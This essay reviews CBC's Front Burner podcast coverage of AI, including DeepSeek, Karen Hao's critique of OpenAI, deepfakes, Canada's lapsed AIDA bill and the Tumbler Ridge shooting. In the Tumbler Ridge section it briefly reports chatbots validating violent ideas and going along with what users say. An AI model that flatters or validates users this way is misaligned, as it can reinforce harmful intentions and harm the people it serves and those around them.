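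It is less clear whether AI needs vast spending. DeepSeek showed that a company could catch up cheaply with what others had already built, but building something more advanced is a different task. Cheaper methods can also lead to more spending, because each dollar buys a better model. OpenAI did not economise in response to R1, and by 2026 Altman was driving the construction of what Farrow and Marantz call a "staggering amount" of infrastructure. The environmental saving was also unclear. Experts did not yet know whether the new model would use less energy overall, according to the summary of *How DeepSeek’s AI Compares To Established Models* (2025), in which Heaven discussed the model on the American radio programme Science Friday.

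CBC presented all this as part of a "deepening AI cold war between the US and China", and its description doesn't mention Canada. The Big Story, by contrast, asked an economist in Toronto what DeepSeek meant for Canada. Slate's *The DeepSeek Panic* (2025), which also had Yang as its guest, asked whether Silicon Valley and Washington were right to panic.

The cold-war framing also makes slowing down for safety look like losing a race between two countries. Bengio had warned about this kind of pressure. He also saw a cheap and powerful model as a safety problem, because more people could misuse it, but in CBC's description the model is a surprise for business and a move in a power struggle. The description does end with the question of where AI is headed and what it is "good for", which is closer to Marx's question than to Bengio's.

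### Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*

*Inside OpenAI's zealous pursuit of AI dominance* came out on 6 August 2025 and, at 33 minutes, is the longest episode discussed here. The guest was Karen Hao, a technology journalist who had published *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, that May. CBC said she would talk about the company's inner workings and its "very real human and environmental impacts".

Hao had spent three days in OpenAI's offices in 2019, before most people had heard of it. The company presented itself as open and collaborative, but "they were actually very secretive," she told the podcaster Michael Safi in *The OpenAI empire*. In her book, which draws on interviews with more than 260 people, she argues that OpenAI has become something like a colonial empire. In Big Think's summary of her case, the company extracts resources and exploits labour while claiming to lift humanity to a higher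 state. The labour includes workers in Kenya who read violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could train its systems to filter it out. The resources include the land, electricity and water that data centres use.

The later trial supports her account of the company's secrecy. She wrote that it hid things from the public, and Toner's testimony about the ChatGPT launch suggests that it also hid things from its board.

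In November 2025 the writer Andy Masley pointed out that Hao's book had overstated the water needs of a data centre Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile. Hao had written that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population, but a mix-up over units had made the figure about a thousand times too high. She publicly acknowledged the error. It was serious and weakened her environmental case, because the example was one of the most striking in the book and readers had good reason to repeat it. It shows that critics of hype can exaggerate too, and that claims about AI's environmental cost need better evidence than one alarming comparison. The error doesn't affect her reporting on secrecy or on the Kenyan workers.

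### A warning, a sales pitch or a distraction

Of the four episode descriptions, the one for the Hao episode challenges Bengio and Hinton most sharply. It presents talk of catastrophe, which was a reason for alarm in the Bengio episode, as a way to raise money. CBC recalled that Altman had first pitched his AI project by comparing it to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, which CBC called "potentially world destroying". CBC said the pitch worked on Elon Musk, who promised a billion dollars.

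The view that warnings about AI serve as a sales pitch has considerable support. If a product could end the world, it must be extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. Companies can even use the danger as a reason to launch. The critic Sam Kriss, quoted in The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, mocked the reasoning that because badly designed AI might kill everyone, a company should get many people using its AI now to find the faults. Musk told the court in 2026 that AI had to be kept away from profit-seekers to stop it "killing us all". OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had been happy with a for-profit company when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Farrow and Marantz found the words "Feel the AGI" on plaques and merchandise at OpenAI's offices, although Sutskever had originally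 used the phrase to caution his colleagues about the risks.

But people also said these things when they had nothing to sell. Sutskever told another director privately that Altman should not have "his finger on the button", and he sent his memos as disappearing messages because he was afraid they would leak. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Bengio asked for a pause, which would have cost the companies money. The fear also extends beyond a few insiders. The New Atlantis, an American journal, cites a 2022 survey in which the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent. The survey shows that many researchers took the possibility seriously before ChatGPT made it a popular concern, though it can't show how likely the disaster is. Altman signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and he too may have been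 sincere, even if he noticed that the danger helped him raise money.

The argument that talk of machines taking over is a distraction is plausible. A government that spends its time on that possibility has less left for the workers and water supplies in Hao's book, and companies may prefer a debate about the distant future to one about last month's wages. But the argument assumes that people who fear catastrophe are less critical of the companies. At OpenAI, the directors who took the danger most seriously were the ones who tried to hold Altman to account. The AI critic Gary Marcus also links the two concerns in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, where he asks whether anyone would want Altman alone to decide on releasing a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon.

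Bengio could accept nearly everything Hao and the trial witnesses have said about OpenAI without changing his mind about AI. He disagrees with the critics of hype about what problems would remain if the companies behaved better. An honest company that paid its workers properly and told its board everything would resolve most of the complaints in these four episodes, but it could still build a system that nobody could stop.

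## Deepfakes, everyday harms and Canadian regulation

AI can cause harm even when the companies behind it are honest and people can still control it. A stranger with ordinary software can copy a singer's voice, and a student can hand in an essay that a chatbot wrote. *Front Burner* covered both subjects in the summer of 2023, soon after CBC invited Yoshua Bengio to explain his call for a pause.

### Lennon's voice and fake Drake songs

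In June 2023, 43 years after John Lennon's death, Paul McCartney revealed that one more Beatles song was coming. Lennon had recorded the song, "Now and Then", as a cassette demo. The other Beatles later tried to finish it but gave up, partly because his voice sounded so poor on the tape. CBC's *The Beatles and the future of AI music*, released on 16 June, presented the song as the latest example of AI's growing presence in music, after fake Drake songs, Kanye West covers made with AI and posthumous "collabs" with the rapper Biggie, which had raised alarm about copyright.

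The Beatles song doesn't really belong with those examples. According to Fortune (2023), the surviving Beatles used a technique that had separated the band's voices from background noise for Peter Jackson's documentary series *Get Back*. Machine learning isolated Lennon's real voice from the cassette, whereas the software behind a fake Drake song produces a performance that Drake never gave.

A commentator for WBUR (2023), a public radio station in Boston, made this distinction on the day the episode came out, finding it less offensive, legally and aesthetically, to clean up a demo than to make famous singers perform songs they had never recorded. Consent mattered too, since Lennon's widow, Yoko Ono, had voluntarily given the tape to the other Beatles. Nobody could ask Lennon, but Drake's imitators had no comparable permission.

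Copyright protects songs and recordings but generally not the sound of a person's voice, so someone who writes a new song and has software sing it as Drake may not have copied anything that copyright covers. Singers imitated this way need a right over their own likeness, as does anyone else whose face or voice is used in a deepfake.

### ChatGPT at university

CBC released *ChatGPT in university* on 31 August 2023, just before the autumn term. CBC noted that there were fewer "breathless headlines" about generative AI's potential and risks, but cited an American survey in which a fifth of college and university students admitted using AI for their coursework. The guest, Simon Lewsen, had written the *Toronto Life* article "CheatGPT". CBC asked whether this was an epidemic of cheating or just a new tool for students.

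The survey figure doesn't measure how many students cheated. A student who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem and a student who submitted an essay it wrote could both have answered yes, and some students who cheated presumably answered no. Whether a particular use counts as cheating also depends on the instructor's rules, which many instructors were still working out in 2023.

CBC's other question, about "what might be lost along the way", was more useful. A student who lets a chatbot write every first draft gets less practice at writing, even if the university allows it. A news programme can easily miss this kind of harm because it is small for each person and has no obvious culprit. The producers returned to it in 2026, when they asked Alex Panetta whether AI was making people dumb.

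### Deepfakes

*Front Burner* had covered deepfakes well before ChatGPT. *The Deepfaking of Anthony Bourdain* (2021) was about the documentary *Roadrunner*, whose director, Morgan Neville, had used the technology to copy the voice of the late chef and broadcaster. The episode discussed the risk that deepfakes pose to "how we perceive our reality". The guest was Karen Hao, then senior AI editor at *MIT Technology Review*. CBC invited her back four years later to discuss her book about OpenAI.

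The closest Front Burner came to a deepfake episode between 2023 and 2025 was CBC's *AI video's groundbreaking, controversial leap forward* (20 February 2024). OpenAI had just demonstrated Sora, a tool that turns written prompts into short, realistic videos. CBC mentioned the possible effects on animation, video games, deepfake videos and "democracy as a whole". The guest was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, and one of the few people with a research background whom the programme has asked about AI.

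OpenAI had not yet released Sora to the public in February 2024, so the episode was about damage that realistic AI video might do to democracy. This harm was still a forecast, although people often class deepfakes as a present harm and loss of control over AI as a speculative one. Much less would have to go wrong for AI video to damage democracy than for people to lose control of AI.

No other episode description that CBC published between mid-November 2023 and late April 2025 mentions deepfakes. The same descriptions show that AI was the main subject of five episodes in 2023 and four in 2024, counting the one on Sora.

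The programme did cover deception by other means. In March 2024, a royal correspondent explained why news agencies had refused to use an apparently manipulated photograph of Kate Middleton, and a reporter described how a large number of Twitter bots had attacked the actor Amber Heard. During the 2025 election campaign, Taylor Owen of McGill University discussed an online media environment that he considered more vulnerable to manipulation than ever. The Middleton affair qualifies the worry from 2021. The public stopped believing an official picture even though no deepfake was involved, so AI isn't the only cause of lost trust, even if it makes convincing fakes much cheaper to produce.

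Sexual deepfakes have the most obvious victims, and CBC covered them at length in a different podcast. In *New Podcast Alert*, Cole introduced *Understood: Deepfake Porn Empire*, a four-part series she hosted about Mr. Deepfakes, once the biggest website for sharing sexual deepfakes. One episode follows Taylor, who discovered at university that someone had targeted her with AI images. She looked for her harasser and found his other targets as well.

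Samantha Cole had already been a guest on *Front Burner* three days after the Sora episode, to discuss a bill on age checks for pornography websites. That spring, the producers also put two episodes of her earlier series about Pornhub in the programme's feed. But no original *Front Burner* episode on sexual deepfakes has turned up for 2023 to 2025. Judging by the descriptions alone, the daily programme treated deepfakes mostly as a problem for entertainment and politics, and left coverage of the people depicted in them to a sister podcast.

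### The law that never passed

For most of this period Canada had an AI bill before Parliament. The government introduced AIDA in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, as the last part of Bill C-27, which was mainly about privacy. The strictest rules were for what AIDA called "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for one would have had to:

- assess the risks of harm and biased results, and take steps to reduce them;
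- monitor whether those steps were working;
- publish a plain-language description of the system;
- tell the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to.

For the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, a company could have faced a fine of C$25 million or 5 per cent of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or financial loss suffered by an individual. That could have covered a fake video that ruined someone's career, but it would have been a poor fit for one that swung an election, because that damage falls on the public as a whole. The definition did not mention existential risk, although rules on testing and monitoring might have helped with it indirectly.

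Critics mostly complained about what the bill left out. It did not say which systems were "high-impact". The government would decide that through regulations, which don't need a further vote in Parliament, and expected to take about two years after the bill passed. MPs were therefore considering duties without knowing who would have them. The minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also have policed it.

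AI changes quickly, and a list drawn up in June 2022 could easily have overlooked chatbots, so there was a reasonable argument for leaving the details open. But the need for flexibility better justifies leaving technical standards to regulations than leaving out the scope of the whole law. The government more or less conceded this in November 2023, when it proposed amendments that named seven high-impact areas, including hiring, health care, policing and the moderation of online content. It also proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

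The amendments addressed much of the criticism but left MPs with a substantially different bill, and a House of Commons committee was still studying C-27 at the end of 2024. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and killed every government bill that had not passed. CBC covered the news the next morning in an interview with Wayne Long, a Liberal MP who had been among the first to call for Trudeau's resignation. The interview's description is about the party's future and does not mention AIDA.

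No *Front Burner* episode about AIDA has turned up from any year. None of the episode descriptions from November 2023 to April 2025 mentions AIDA or Bill C-27, even though that period includes the amendments, most of the committee's work and the bill's death.

In the three months after the government proposed its amendments to AIDA, Front Burner covered other technology legislation, with episodes about Google's deal with Ottawa under the Online News Act, the age-check bill and the online harms bill. These were easier to turn into a story. Google had threatened to limit Canadians' access to news, Pornhub said it might block Canadians altogether, and critics had warned that an earlier version of the online harms bill could lead to censorship. AIDA would have changed nothing that an ordinary listener could see until its regulations arrived years later.

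*Front Burner* seems never to have devoted an episode to the bill with which Canada proposed to regulate AI. This is the most surprising gap in its AI coverage, because it is a Canadian news podcast and it asked one of Canada's best-known scientists how AI could threaten humanity. The online harms bill was a partial substitute, since it also covered sexual deepfakes, but both bills died in the same prorogation.

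### Evan Solomon's 30-day sprint

By the time the programme covered federal AI policy, the government had changed its emphasis. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence in May 2025, said soon afterwards that he would focus less on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. In October he began a "30-day sprint" to settle a national AI strategy. CBC released *Canada's bet on an AI boom* on 14 October, about halfway through the sprint, with Murad Hemmadi of *The Logic* as the guest.

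CBC described the aim as finding an approach to AI that would "boost the Canadian economy". The case for doing so rests largely on productivity, the amount workers produce in an hour, which economists link directly to living standards. In May 2024 CBC had devoted an episode to Canada's poor productivity, which the Bank of Canada was calling an emergency. If AI helps people get more done, a country with weak productivity has more reason than most to adopt it quickly. Ministers were also under pressure from business. In February 2025 another reporter from *The Logic* had described on the programme Canadian technology executives who felt slighted by the Liberals and were moving towards the Conservatives.

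The word "bet" in the title implies that the boom might not come. Beyond the government's economic aim, CBC also asked what the strategy could mean for jobs, society and the environment. It did not mention safety or loss of control, the whole reason for inviting Bengio two and a half years earlier.

Civil-society critics objected that a month was too short and that industry had too much influence over the result. Solomon had some reason to hurry, because AIDA had spent two and a half years in Parliament without passing. But a short deadline favours those who already have a submission prepared, who tend to be companies and their lobbyists. A tenants' group worried about landlords using AI to screen applicants would probably need more than 30 days just to consult its members.

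Ottawa emphasized growth but also funded safety research, including Bengio's work at LawZero. The funding may do some good, but it imposes no obligations on OpenAI or anyone else.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge killer

That lack of obligations became a national story in February 2026, after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It emerged that OpenAI had suspended the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June for describing scenarios involving gun violence. People at the company had debated telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and decided against it.

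CBC's 34-minute episode *ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooter* came out on 26 February 2026, after Solomon had summoned an OpenAI policy executive to a meeting. CBC said the meeting had produced "no new information" about what the killer and the chatbot had written to each other or why OpenAI had not alerted the police. The government said it expected the company to change but presented regulation as an option rather than a certainty. Guest host Jason Markusoff spoke with Maggie Harrison Dupré, a senior writer at the technology site *Futurism*, about how chatbots can validate violent ideas and why the calls for regulation weren't louder.

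Those calls soon grew. In early March, The Law Bytes Podcast's *The Privacy and Surveillance Risks of AI Chatbot Reporting to Police* (2026) called the aftermath one of the fastest-moving technology policy debates in recent memory. Within ten days, the discussion had moved from the crime to reporting to police and possible AI regulation.

As that podcast's title suggests, a duty to report has a drawback. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that screening software catches all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. Among ten million users, it would flag ten attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Some of the innocent would be novelists, and others would be people in distress who might stop confiding in anyone if they thought the police were reading.

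This is a strong argument against automatically reporting every flagged conversation, but a much weaker one against reporting in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where people at OpenAI had found the material serious enough to discuss calling the police. A law could require reporting only after a person has reviewed the conversation and found a credible threat. But nobody outside OpenAI can judge how clear the warning was in Tumbler Ridge without seeing what the killer wrote, or knowing how many similar accounts the company suspended that were not followed by violence.

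AIDA would probably not have filled this gap. The bill as introduced would have required companies to notify a minister of serious harm from their systems, but not to report dangerous users to the police. Its general duty to reduce risks might have been more relevant to Dupré's subject, the tendency of chatbots to go along with what users say. A company can work on that without reporting anyone, by changing how the chatbot responds.

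The courts may get answers sooner than Parliament does. O'Brien and Khan reported in *OpenAI Back in Court Over Canada School Shooter's Use of ChatGPT* that victims' families had sued the company in San Francisco for negligence and wrongful death over the shooter's interactions with the chatbot before the attack. The families still have to prove their case, but an American court can order a company to hand over documents, which Solomon did not get from his meeting.

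### Tristan Harris and the AI race

On 11 May 2026 CBC released *The perils of unregulated AI*, a 30-minute episode with Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. CBC began with recent polls in which Canadians were increasingly concerned about the growth of AI, and contrasted this concern with a race "hurtling forward with few guardrails". Harris has argued that the race is dangerous and will have profound consequences. CBC's description also mentioned his appearance in a documentary subtitled *Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*.

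The title slightly exaggerates Canada's situation, because privacy, consumer and criminal law still apply when someone uses AI. But after AIDA died, the country had no general law written for AI. CBC also raised a complaint missing from its earlier descriptions, that people often have little choice about using AI because their jobs now include it. Workers can resent this even if they don't believe AI will ever escape human control.

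The polls are a reason for politicians to act, but they don't show which law people want. Someone whose employer makes them use a chatbot might want stronger rights at work, and the families in Tumbler Ridge might want a duty to report threats. Canada could pass both laws by itself. It could do much less about the race that worries Harris, because most leading companies are American or Chinese.
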